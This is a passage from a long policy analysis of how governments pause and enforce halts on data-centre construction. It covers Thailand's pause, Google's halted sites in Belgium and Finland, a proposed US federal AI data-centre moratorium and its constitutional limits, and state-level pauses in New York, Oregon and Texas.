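Officials had said that the coming standards would apply to projects under construction as well as new ones, with time to adjust. A developer who ignored the request and kept building in September therefore risked having to move a fuel tank or replace a cooling system the following year. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that the likely requirements, such as recirculated cooling water, were fairly easy to predict. A developer confident of meeting them had little reason to wait.

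The permits that developers still needed gave the government more leverage. Thai developers deal separately with the electricity utility, the water authority and the local building regulator, so a project already under construction may still lack permits it needs to open. The energy ministry had stopped licensing large backup fuel tanks until new safety standards were ready, according to An ninh Thủ đô, a Vietnamese newspaper. A developer without a tank licence could finish construction but might be unable to run the site reliably. Tom's Hardware also warned that the government could delay permits or raise the cost of power connections for firms that carried on, though it reported no case of this.

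In July the National Energy Policy Council had approved a rule requiring large data centres to provide a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht (about $134,000) for each megawatt of electricity capacity they reserve. They get half of it back when they use 50% of the planned capacity and the rest when they use 70%, according to The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026). Fallow Lane would have to guarantee 450 million baht (about $13 million), less than 0.5% of the site's cost.

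The guarantee would deter speculators with no money to build, as intended, but it gives genuine developers no reason to pause. It may even encourage them to build faster, because it stays in place until the data centre is using a good deal of power, so a developer who finishes sooner gets it back sooner.

A proposed electricity tariff would cost developers much more. Officials were considering charging data centres 5 to 6 baht per kilowatt-hour, compared with a general rate of 3.95. For Fallow Lane running full-time, the difference would be roughly $27 million to $53 million a year. But developers would pay the higher rate whether or not they had paused, so the tariff would discourage building in general and do little to enforce the request.

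### How many developers stopped

No official count of the developers who stopped has appeared. *Thái Lan lần đầu ban hành quy định riêng*, a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, comes closest. It says that "many" projects paused while officials completed the rules and could resume only after going through a new central approval process. It names no projects and does not separate buildings under construction from projects that were already waiting for permits.

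The official totals for September and November probably count different things. In September Danucha counted 35 data centres in operation and 49 under construction, while VOV's figures for November are 63 and 20. If these were comparable, 28 data centres would have opened and 29 projects would have left construction in two months, which would mean that developers had finished their buildings during the pause. VOV may have taken its construction figure from the BOI's November list, which also has 20 projects with construction permits but covers only projects the BOI has approved.

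There is no evidence of physical compliance at any particular site. It is also unclear whether developers complied on paper, because the Thai government does not appear to have published any of their replies. Satellite images of the 49 sites from September and October would largely settle the question of physical compliance, as they did for China's coal plants, but Thailand would first have to publish the sites' locations.

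### The rules of November

The committee had planned to draft standards within a month. It announced the main requirements on 27 October and the cabinet approved them on 10 November, a little over two months after the request. The policy sorts data centres into seven classes by power. Those of 20 MW or more must be in industrial estates, while smaller ones may be in commercial areas, according to VietnamPlus' *Thailand tightens regulations on data centres*. Noise at the boundary may not exceed 70 decibels, and operators must recirculate cooling water and test it before discharge.

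For the 49, the most important provision was the transition period, which gives eligible projects approved before 14 August a year to meet the environmental guidelines. Ekniti told investors that the government was not changing the rules retroactively, but that existing sites would have to adapt to the new safety and environmental standards. A developer with a half-built hall can therefore expect to keep its permit but may have to change the building. Developers who kept building appear to have received the same year as those who stopped, which will not encourage developers to cooperate with the next request.

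New projects must go through a central screening body. The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026) reported that applications should open in early 2027. The agencies still have to amend the underlying laws and regulations. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand’s Cabinet Approves New Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this will take about a year.

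The 20 MW limit creates a new opportunity for threshold splitting. Six halls of 17 MW would need slightly more power in total than Fallow Lane, and each could go in a commercial area unless the detailed rules count neighbouring halls together. Developers had applied for permission to build six data centres in Bangkok that needed between 9 and 23 MW each, so some were already planning data centres close to that size.

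Thailand approved 913 billion baht of projects on 6 May, as AsiaOne's *Thailand approves $36b of investment projects, led by $31b from TikTok* (2026) reported that day. News reports in November made it look as if the approvals had come during the country's pause. EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026), published on 7 November, described them without giving a date. The May approvals conflict with a claim in TechRepublic's *Thailand Asks 49 Data Centers to Pause* (2026) that the BOI had stopped approving data centres in April. The Nation's description of a slowdown in considering new projects fits the dates better.

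### Data centres registered as warehouses

The Thai government also did not know exactly which projects it was pausing. Some data centres were on the business register as warehouses, according to The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026). The problem became public when residents complained about a data centre being built next to a Bangkok hospital, and the governor acknowledged that such buildings could get permits as warehouses.

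Some owners probably registered data centres as warehouses innocently, because the register had no category for data centres and a large windowless building full of equipment resembles a warehouse. But An ninh Thủ đô reported that the digital ministry also warned of owners who had converted commercial warehouses into data centres to get around town planning. In both cases, an official who searches the register for data centres will not find the building, and its owner can truthfully say that a halt order does not name it.

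Electricity records are a better place to look for disguised data centres. Bangkok's existing data centres draw about 8 MW on average, which no ordinary warehouse needs. Large stores of backup fuel are another clue, and officials found nearly 429,000 litres of diesel at one data centre in the city's Bang Kapi district. Chinese miners who posed as data centres had a plausible explanation for their heavy electricity use, but a data centre posing as a warehouse would not if the utility and the planning office compared their records.

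The November policy defines a data centre by the equipment inside and a total load of at least 0.5 MW, whether the facility serves its owner, an affiliate or outside customers. Agencies will record permits, electricity demand and water demand in a shared database, and the commerce authorities are to create a business category for data centres. An earlier proposal would have treated every data centre above 2 MW as a factory, but the committee thought the threshold too low and sent the proposal back.

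### A size gap and a missing power

If Fallow Lane were half-built in either country, construction could lawfully continue. The Dutch government chose to spare projects that had permits, while the Thai government wanted to stop them but couldn't. The two pauses differ more in how they treat developers without a permit. Under the Dutch rule, a single-storey Fallow Lane outside the exempt areas can never get one, but the developer can add a floor to the design and apply again. The Thai freeze holds up all new applications regardless of design, but only until the new process opens.

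The Dutch gap would be easier to close than Thailand's. If the definition required either 10 hectares or 70 MW, the existing aggregation clause would cover a new set of towers like Amsterdam's. Thailand has to amend several laws before it can enforce its standards, and many of the 49 buildings could be finished by then.

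## Google's building sites in Belgium and Finland, 2026

The Dutch and Thai pauses applied to whole classes of data centre, but in the autumn of 2026 officials in Belgium and Finland halted three individual sites, all Google's. The Belgian order came from the region of Wallonia, because Belgium's regions control planning, not the national government. Wallonia therefore had the authority that Thailand's committee lacked, and its inspectors stopped the work in person when the building was nearly finished.

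### The permits

The Belgian site is a former mine of about 50 hectares near Charleroi, spanning the municipalities of Farciennes, Aiseau-Presles and Sambreville. Google is developing it through its subsidiary Crystal Computing. Regional officials granted a permit in February 2024 on conditions that included a preference for air cooling over water, according to RTL's *Permis accordé pour le futur data center de Google à Farciennes* (2024). Construction of the first of three planned buildings began that April.

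Tweakers' *Google krijgt vergunning voor datacenter in Wallonië*, written when officials granted the 2024 permit, says that it covered one building of 7,500 square metres and that Google had not yet applied for the other two, of 20,000 and 30,000. Most accounts from 2026 describe the permit as covering all three. Google says it holds several permits for the campus, so permission for the other two may have come later. The scope of the 2024 permit matters because Google relies on its original permission to justify some of the disputed work.

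In 2025 Google asked to merge the second and third buildings into one and to cool it with water from the Sambre, the river beside the site. It wanted to pump 600 cubic metres an hour and return less than a quarter of it, according to Clubic's *Google a dû suspendre le chantier d’un data center en Belgique*. Pumping at that rate all year would take about 5.3 billion litres, though the new data centre would presumably not always pump at full rate. Greenpeace says Google's existing data centre at Saint-Ghislain uses about a billion litres a year.

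The regional administration approved the change in April 2026. Local opponents appealed, and in August, during a severe drought, the region's planning minister, François Desquesnes, overturned the approval. He said climate change meant the river could no longer be relied on for enough water.

Google says it had started work under the April permit. HeadTopics' *Google accuse de construire illégalement un datacenter à Farciennes*, a machine-written summary of a report by the Flemish broadcaster VRT, dates the start to 14 August and the minister's decision to 16 August. 16 August was a Sunday, so neither date is very reliable. If the sequence is right, Google began building with a valid permit that it knew opponents were challenging, lost the permit almost at once, and kept building.

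### Greenpeace's pictures and the inspection

Regional inspectors do not seem to have visited the site between August and late November. Greenpeace, which supports the local opponents, monitored it instead, using satellite images, as researchers had done with China's coal plants, and a drone. On Wednesday 25 November it announced an urgent legal request, saying the drone images showed construction advancing quickly that month.

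Desquesnes ordered inspections that week, and inspectors arrived on Thursday 26 November. Raphaël Stokis, the regional official responsible for planning permits there, told the broadcaster RTBF that they had found a three-hectare building "more or less finished" and already weatherproof. He said the inspectors had told about 300 workers to stop and would confirm the order to Google in writing, according to the translation in ITPro's *Tech giants aren't above the law* (2026).

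The region announced the order on Friday and said it would send a report to prosecutors about what its spokesman, Nicolas Yernaux, called a "major offence". On Saturday Google said it had halted work, according to Khaleej Times' *Google halts construction of Belgian data centre on authorities' order* (2026). Ta Nea's *Google* (2026) reported that by then a written order had followed the spoken one.

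Google had built for about three months without a permit for the merged building, and the region stopped it within about a day of Greenpeace going public. The region hadn't acted earlier because it hadn't found out, or perhaps hadn't wanted to. Satellite images of a site this size were available all autumn, and the region already knew that Google was contesting its decision.

Images alone could not prove the offence, though, because Google was allowed to build something on the site. Even the building's size was ambiguous, because one of the three separate buildings Google had planned in 2023 was also to be 30,000 square metres. Someone had to compare the structure with the approved drawings, and the region was best placed to do that.

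Relying on campaigners also lets them choose which sites get checked. Greenpeace was watching this site because residents had organised against it. An equally illegal data centre on an industrial estate with no residents nearby might have opened before anyone asked to see its permit.

There is fairly good evidence that work stopped. Google said so publicly, and Greenpeace, which had a strong motive to contradict it, welcomed the halt and promised to keep watching. Images from December would be better evidence, but they would need some interpretation. A few vehicles by the gate would not amount to a breach, because Google is keeping people on the site for safety, according to HeadTopics' *Google suspend le Data Center à Aiseau-Presles suite à l'arrêt du chantier*.

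### Did the appeal keep the permit alive?

Google challenged the minister's decision before the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, on 17 October. If that challenge had suspended the decision, the April permit might have stayed in force and the work done that autumn might have been legal.

Google's appeal almost certainly did not suspend the minister's decision. Stokis says the decision remains in effect despite the appeal, according to HeadTopics' summary of the VRT report. This is the general rule for the Council of State: an official decision continues to apply while the court considers whether to annul it, unless the court separately orders a suspension. *Google, obligată să oprească lucrările în Belgia* (Moise, 2026) reports that the company asked for suspension as well as annulment, which would have been unnecessary if suspension were automatic. The court does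 not appear to have granted a suspension before the inspectors arrived.

Google had apparently benefited from a similar rule earlier in the year, when it could use the April permit even though opponents had appealed against it. A developer in that position can build at its own risk while the appeal is pending. After August, Google had lost its permit for the merged building.

Google's public defence is therefore mostly about what work it did. The company says in The Brussels Times' *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved* that since the annulment it has mainly maintained the site and kept it safe, and has also continued work allowed under the original permit, which nobody disputes. The first claim has some merit, since builders can't sensibly leave an open structure exposed through a winter of litigation, and a roof protects what is already built. But a roof is also the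 next step in finishing a building, and 300 workers are a lot for maintenance.

The second claim depends on the drawings. Yernaux accepts that Google could have continued building under the first permit. Boursorama's *Google contraint de suspendre un chantier de "data center" faute de permis* reports his complaint that Google put up the new building as if it had the amended permit. If the foundations and walls follow the merged design, a permit for separate buildings probably does not cover them.

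The Council of State will hold a public hearing on 7 January 2027, and its ruling may come later. A win for Google might not restore the April permit immediately, because the minister might have to decide the opponents' appeal again. It would still help Google defend itself against any prosecution, since the company could argue that it should never have lost the permit.

### Who had to stop

The order reached people at several levels of the project within two days. Stokis described telling the workers to stop, while according to AFP's report in The Korea Times, *Belgian authorities force Google to halt data center construction*, the inspectors told Google's representatives. Both probably happened during the same visit.

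Speaking directly to the workers avoided having to trace a project through its owners. A crew can stop work without knowing whether Google or Crystal Computing owns the land. At Fallow Lane, an inspector with the power to address the crew could bypass the province, the city and the subsidiary. A builder who has heard the order in person also can't later claim not to have been told.

However, a spoken order is a poor way to settle exactly what must stop. ITPro puts the workforce for the whole complex at 1,200, so as many as 900 people may have been on other shifts or on parts of the campus that nobody considered illegal. The builder, which has not been publicly named, may also need something in writing to excuse late delivery.

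Google announced the halt, but that does not settle which company is legally responsible. Its subsidiary Crystal Computing applied for the amended permit and is the obvious addressee for the written order, but Stokis said the order would go to Google. The region has not said publicly which company its report to prosecutors names, or whether the report names the builder. If prosecutors charged only Crystal Computing, Google could pay the fine and treat it as a building cost.

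Google seems to have stopped more than it had to. It said it would consult the authorities even about construction that the original permit allowed. The company has spent billions of euros in Belgium and will need more permits there, so it has good reason to interpret an order broadly. A developer with a single site and a loan to repay might have kept building on another part of the campus.

### What can still happen to the building

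Gerke (2026), in *Behörden stoppen Bau eines neuen Rechenzentrums von Google*, reports that the building's shell is complete, which leaves less for a stop-work order to prevent. But if the costs divide as they do at Fallow Lane, most of the spending is still to come, and the order could block that spending as long as it also covers installing servers.

Prosecutors in Charleroi have 90 days to decide whether to bring a case, according to HeadTopics. If the period began on 27 November, it ends on 25 February, seven weeks after the hearing, so prosecutors could first see how the judges react to Google's arguments. A conviction could bring a fine, though the region has not said how large, and a fine alone would leave the building standing.

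Google could also apply for a permit that covers the work it has already done, which planners call regularisation. This seems the most likely outcome, because the minister objected to the water use but apparently not to merging the buildings, and his own administration had accepted the larger building in April. Google could ask to keep the building and cool it with air. It would have to redesign the cooling and perhaps find room for many more fans, but it would keep the single large building it wanted. Chinese provinces regularised illegal power stations in much the same way.

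Demolition would take away everything Google had gained by continuing to build, but it becomes harder to justify as a building nears completion because more money and material would be wasted. The region would also have to explain why it was demolishing one large data centre on land where, by most accounts, it had already allowed two smaller ones. The region does not appear to have raised the possibility of demolition in public.

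It would be much simpler for the region to leave the building alone and refuse permission to pump water from the Sambre, which would directly address the minister's objection. A hall designed for river cooling could not run at full power without the river, and inspectors could spot an unauthorised pumping station much more easily than an unauthorised server. Refusing electricity would be less targeted, because the first building has an undisputed permit and needs power too. The utility would have to cut off the merged building separately.

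### The Finnish halts

On 6 October 2026, Finland's national Licensing and Supervision Agency ordered Tuike Finland Oy, a Google subsidiary, to suspend preparatory work at Muhos and Kajaani in the north of the country. No data centre had yet been built at either site. Finnish rules required an environmental impact assessment for each project, and neither assessment was finished. According to Qazinform's *Finland orders Google unit to halt work at 2 planned data centers*, the company had to stop immediately, and no later than 23 October, and had until 14 October to explain itself and say whether it would comply.

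Unlike the spoken order in Belgium, the Finnish order listed work that had to stop, including felling trees, digging, quarrying, moving earth and building site roads. Planning, measurements and soil surveys could continue, along with other work whose effects were small and easy to reverse. If the company disobeyed, the agency could consider enforcement, including a conditional fine, which becomes payable only if the company fails to comply. The agency said it preferred voluntary compliance.

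Tuike had already cleared 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani, according to CNews' *Под угрозой крупнейшая инвестиция Google в Европе* (2026). The clearing at Muhos alone removed an estimated 250,000 trees. As in Belgium, outsiders noticed first. An AFP journalist came across the clearing while reporting, and the agency then opened an inquiry, according to ChannelNews' *Forêt détruite sans autorisation* (2026).

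Google said it had acted in good faith under Finland's Forest Act but had fallen short of its own standards. The forestry argument has some basis, since owners of commercial forest normally fell trees. Verkkouutiset's *Google suunnittelee jättimäistä datakeskusta Suomeen* reported that the land was mostly commercial forest when the Finnish state agreed in November 2024 to sell Google about 1,400 hectares at the two sites for more than €27 million. But the contractors had also stripped topsoil, built roads and storage areas and installed a stormwater system, according to UA.News' *Finland’s regulator halts Google’s preparatory work for data centers*. That work is hard to describe as forestry. The agency believed an assessment is supposed to examine such effects before they happen, while there are still alternatives to consider.

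The national government had both supported the project and halted work on it. It had sold the land, and the prime minister had welcomed the sale as a basis for investment. Weeks before the halt, Google had announced at least €13 billion of spending in Finland, its largest single investment in Europe. The agency still halted work, but only preparatory work at two of the four locations in that programme. It expected the final assessment reports later in the year, so the halt might last only a few months.

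It is not clear whether the work stopped. Google promised to follow the agency's guidance, according to Reporter.gr's *Google*, but a promise is at most paper compliance, and no inspection report or dated image from after 23 October has become public. Checking would be easier than in Belgium because forest clearing happens outdoors.

In late October, Finnish police announced a criminal investigation into the environmental impact of the work at Muhos, according to an AFP report in Boursorama. The outcome of the investigation may matter more to the next developer than the halt does, because it concerns clearing that Google had already finished. Google says it plans to plant trees on 130 hectares at Muhos, about 40% of the area it cleared.

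## A federal moratorium in the United States and the limits on commanding states

In the United States, as in Belgium, the national government does not control planning. The states control it and leave most of it to cities and counties. A bill before Congress would halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide. If it became law, federal officials would have to enforce it without being able to order county building inspectors to help.

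### The moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same text in the House of Representatives on 24 June. Under the bill, the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" until Congress has passed certain other laws. The word "proceed" means the bill would also stop half-built sites such as Fallow Lane, which the Dutch freeze would have spared if they had permits. Finished data centres could keep running but not upgrade. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so replacing old chips with better ones might count.

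A data centre falls under the bill if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so two would bring a rack to the threshold. A developer could avoid meeting these criteria by installing one server per rack and cooling it with air, but would need a much bigger building. The bill also covers a site of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. This would probably cover the bigger building once it opened, but not during construction, when no company would be using it to develop or run models.

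The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, so Amsterdam's three towers would count as a single 99 MW project. It has no test for land area, so a developer could not avoid the rule by adding floors. Ten 10 MW sites in ten different towns would each stay under the power threshold, and only the vague "at scale" test could cover them.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before their release, distribute the economic gains fairly, protect electricity bills and the environment, and let affected communities approve or reject each data centre. One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. In practice, only this last requirement has much legal force, because a later Congress could lift the moratorium whenever it had the votes, even if it had met none of the other conditions.

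The energy secretary would enforce the moratorium and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison sentence for building illegally. By contrast, a separate bill on environmental reporting would let the Environmental Protection Agency penalise data-centre operators that fail to file reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

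The moratorium would still have some force without a penalty. The Justice Department could probably ask a federal judge for an injunction, and a company that ignored it would risk punishment for contempt of court. Banks might also stop lending to a project that had become illegal. But the bill doesn't specify who must comply, so the government would have to decide whether to sue the parent company, the subsidiary or the builder.

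Neither version had left committee by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and its page on the House bill, which had 15 sponsors. A group of House Democrats called for the bill's passage on 17 November, two weeks after their party won both chambers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

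The moratorium bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump is in office, although its prospects have improved since July. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that month that the House energy committee was not considering a moratorium, but the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, has since called for one. Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026). They would normally need 60 votes to pass the bill and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto from Trump, who wants faster construction.

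### A county that keeps issuing permits

Suppose the bill passes, and Fallow Lane is in an American county whose commissioners want it finished. Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, showed this kind of support in spring 2026, when they voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre despite local protests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The commissioners at Fallow Lane keep issuing building permits after the federal halt.

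Congress can bind the developer directly. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states, and that power almost certainly covers a $3 billion building used to sell computing across the country. Federal law overrides state law, so the county's permit would be no defence. The developer would be like a builder who has a local permit for a house but lacks the federal permit required to fill in the wetland under it.

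Federal law also preempts, or displaces, state and local rules that conflict with it. If the county fined the developer for missing a construction deadline, the courts would refuse to enforce the fine, because the developer could not meet the deadline without breaking federal law. The moratorium bill has no preemption clause, but courts would not need one for a conflict this direct.

Congress could not order the county's inspectors to visit Fallow Lane and post a stop-work notice. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a gun-control law that required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriffs, five to four, under what is called the anti-commandeering rule: the federal government cannot make state or local officers carry out a federal programme, however small the burden.

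A federal order that only told the county to stop issuing permits would also be unconstitutional. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) concerned a federal law that prohibited states from authorising sports betting. The sports leagues argued that forbidding a state to act was different from ordering it to act. The court rejected the distinction and held that a federal law can displace state law only if it regulates private parties. Congress can therefore ban the construction itself, but the county may go on issuing permits. Those permits would give nobody a right to build, though a developer who carries on may cite them as evidence of good faith.

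The moratorium's text avoids both problems because it prohibits construction and gives no orders to states. Federal inspectors would therefore have to find the sites themselves. The county's permit files would be the best guide, but the Supreme Court left open in *Printz* whether Congress can require local officials merely to hand over information.

The city-owned utility has less protection from federal commands than the permit office. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on states' sale of drivers' personal data, partly because the limits also applied to private sellers. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably forbid all utilities, public or private, to connect a banned data centre. The moratorium bill doesn't do this, although such a ban would be one of the easier ways to stop Fallow Lane without the county's help.

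Congress can also require state regulators to consider a federal policy without requiring them to adopt it. The Supreme Court allowed this for electricity rules in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, would similarly direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, and critics called it symbolic because states could consider the idea and do nothing. Concern about constitutional limits may partly explain the bill's weakness, although Congress could have chosen stronger methods.

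### Paying states to help

Congress can offer states money on condition that they enforce a federal policy. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The amount at stake for South Dakota was less than half of 1% of the state budget. The court required such conditions to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money.

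*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) limited how much pressure Congress can put on states by threatening their federal funds. The Affordable Care Act had required states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing federal Medicaid funds. Those funds made up over 10% of the average state's budget. Seven justices found that this left states with no real choice, and Chief Justice John Roberts compared it to "a gun to the head". The court has never said what share of a state's budget, between half of 1% and 10%, must be at stake before a funding condition becomes coercive.

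Congress could therefore offer Fallow Lane's county $2 million in new energy grants if its inspectors helped to enforce the moratorium. The county could refuse, and might do so if it expected to collect more than that in property tax from the data centre. A threat to withhold the whole state's Medicaid funds because one county kept issuing permits would almost certainly fail in court, both because the amount is so large and because health care has little to do with data centres.

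In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump directed agencies to identify funds they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". The order also proposed a federal law to override state AI rules. The Regulatory Review notes that the order exempted data-centre laws from that proposal but not from the funding provision. Presidents have less freedom than Congress to attach conditions to federal funds, and courts have blocked several attempts to add immigration-enforcement conditions that Congress had not approved.

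None of these limits protects a county from its own state. West Virginia has prohibited its counties and municipalities from restricting data centres "in any way". A state legislature that wanted a halt could likewise take away a county's power to permit data centres.

### The offshore wind orders

In 2025 the Interior Department used its powers over offshore leases to issue seven abrupt stop-work orders against five wind projects. No county could obstruct these orders, because the federal government controls the seabed beyond three nautical miles from most of the coast and leases areas of it to wind developers.

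| Project | Ordered to stop | Free to resume | Days | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind 1 | 16 April 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 33 | The department lifted the order |
| Revolution Wind | 22 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 31 | Injunction |
| Revolution Wind | 22 December 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 21 | Injunction |
| Empire Wind 1 | 22 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 24 | Injunction |
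| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 22 December 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 25 | Injunction |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 22 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 36 | Injunction |
| Sunrise Wind | 22 December 2025 | 2 February 2026 | 42 | Injunction |

The developers stopped offshore construction while they fought the orders, apart from work needed for safety. They had good reason to obey because they depended on federal leases and a ship installing turbines is hard to hide. Equinor, which owns Empire Wind, estimated that the first halt cost about $50 million a week, and the developers of Revolution Wind estimated that theirs cost more than $2 million a day.

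The department's reasons changed from order to order. In April it claimed that the previous administration had rushed Empire Wind's approval. It lifted that order after talks with New York's governor, without a court ruling. In August it halted Revolution Wind, which was about 80% complete and had passed years of federal review. It cited national security but gave almost no detail. In December it cited classified findings about the risks of all five projects, including interference with radar.

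Federal law lets judges set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice an agency must explain its decision and take account of the facts. The judges found that the developers were likely to show that the department had not justified these suspensions, though they did not generally deny that it could suspend work for national security. In the Vineyard Wind case, the judge noted that the government was letting finished turbines run while stopping work on the others, even though its stated concern was about turbines in operation.

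Developers also had to show that waiting for a full trial would cause harm that a court could not repair later. Construction schedules made this fairly easy to show. Empire Wind's owners said they would probably have to abandon the project if work did not resume by 16 January, because they would lose a specialised ship. The court granted the injunction on 15 January. These preliminary rulings did not finally decide whether the orders were lawful, but a temporary injunction can give a developer enough time to complete a nearly finished project.

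A moratorium passed by Congress would avoid much of this, because the rule against arbitrary decisions applies to agencies, not Congress. The energy secretary would still have to defend a decision that a particular building counted as an AI data centre. Owners could also claim compensation under the Constitution for losing the use of their property. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, but a moratorium with no end date would be harder to defend as temporary.

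### New York's permit pause

While the federal bill is in committee, states are using permits they already control. New York's legislature voted on 4 June 2026 to pause permits for data centres above 20 MW for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, which pauses discretionary environmental permits for a year and sets the threshold at 50 MW, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

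WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reported that the state had 30 applications pending. Fallow Lane would have to wait if it still needed one of these permits, but the order doesn't stop a builder who already has them all. The state enforces the order by withholding permits, as with Thailand's freeze on approvals, so inspectors need to look only for developers who build without a permit, which was already illegal.

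Hochul's pause may also have met less resistance because it burdens the industry less. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports it over the legislature's version. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that Hochul has suggested developers should later pay communities $1 million for each megawatt. Fallow Lane's developer would owe $100 million, about 3% of the project's cost, and might well pay it to avoid waiting another year.

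Oregon has used a similar method. In October Governor Tina Kotek told regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027, as KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported. Her earlier halt applied only to state land, so developers could still build on private land.

### Texas and the grid

Texas first acted through the electricity grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the state's utility commission and to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, telling them to audit every data centre seeking a connection before approving any more. ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the new requests were for data centres. That is equivalent to more than 4,000 sites the size of Fallow Lane, though developers often request power at several sites and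 build at only one.

The Office of the Texas Governor's press release, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), made the order sound broader than it was. It said the audit must finish "before any data center project moves forward", but the letter itself, Abbott (2026), held up only approvals of "additional data centers". KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects faced possible delays and many others did not.

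Developers who planned to generate their own power could largely avoid the grid pause until 21 September. That day, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues the air permits gas turbines need, to halt permits for data centres as well. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that this order had no fixed end date.

In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the environmental commission was still approving construction permits linked to data centres. The commission said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The most likely explanation is that the software approved routine applications without anyone checking them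 against the governor's letter. As in Belgium and Finland, outsiders found the breach, but this time they found it in the state's own records.

The environmental halt lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost his re-election bid on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the commission that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how projects would affect communities, and the commission resumed reviewing permits. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects; about 33 had not replied. Its full findings were not due until 10 December.

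At least one developer has already benefited. The commission issued SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre in south Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Hinojosa takes office in January, so other developers have about two months to get permits that she may find difficult to revoke. A halt that depends on a governor's letter can be ended by another letter, and developers can use the election calendar to judge roughly when they need to get their permits.

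### Who should decide

Counties are closest to the damage but often lack the power to prevent it. Texas counties generally cannot zone land. When Hill County adopted the state's first county moratorium, a developer sued for $100 million and the commissioners withdrew the moratorium within two weeks. WilmerHale reports that the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In North Carolina, another developer is challenging Chatham County's moratorium because the company had spent more than $11 million after the county confirmed in writing that its project was allowed.

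Local control has worked better where the law supports it. Oldham County in Kentucky ended its moratorium's exemption for pending applications, and the developer of a 100 MW data centre, the same size as Fallow Lane, gave up on the county, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). At least 100 localities had approved moratoriums by July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Supporters of local control can also argue that residents know whether their wells run dry, and that a county that wants the jobs should be free to accept the noise.

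The main problem with local restrictions is displacement. Oldham County's decision did not stop the developer from building the same data centre elsewhere, and 38 states offer data centres some form of tax incentive. A national moratorium would stop developers from moving to another state, but not to another country. The case for a national rule seems much stronger for the other aim of the moratorium's sponsors, which is to slow AI itself. A county can measure its groundwater but cannot judge whether a model is safe, and a model trained in Utah can harm people in Kentucky.

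Opponents in both parties worry that a national halt would give China the lead in AI. Brookings objects that a pause achieves little unless officials use the time to gather data and write better rules. The same objection applies to state pauses. Texas, for example, resumed permitting before publishing the audit that was supposed to inform its permit decisions.

A governor's pause on data centres might not delay projects on federal land, because Congress has broad power over federal property and can override state land-use rules there. The Trump administration has promoted data centres on federal land partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News. On 11 November, Maxine Dexter, a Democratic representative from Oregon, introduced a bill to ban data centres on public lands, which would block such projects without giving orders to any state.

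## United States orders that reach subsidiaries and foreign data centres

The federal government cannot force a county inspector to halt the work at Fallow Lane, but for decades it has tried to give orders to companies in other countries, usually on the grounds that an American parent owns the company or that the company uses American goods. Obeying such an order can bring the company into conflict with the government of the country where it operates.

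### Dresser France

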